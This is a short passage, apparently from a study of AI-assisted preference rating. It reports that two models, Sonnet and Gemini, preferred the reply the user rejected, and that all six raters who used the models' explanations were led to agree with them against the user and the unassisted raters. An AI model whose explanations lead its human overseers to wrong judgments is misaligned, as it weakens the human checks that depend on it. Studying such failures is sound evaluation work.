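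The scores were low partly because neither the raters nor the models saw the earlier conversation. In one pair, the user had asked whether music could have harmful effects. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a film. The user preferred that reply, and so did all three unassisted raters. Sonnet and Gemini chose the other one. All six raters assisted by the models agreed with them, after Sonnet's explanation described the film question as out of place and Gemini's treated it as irrelevant.
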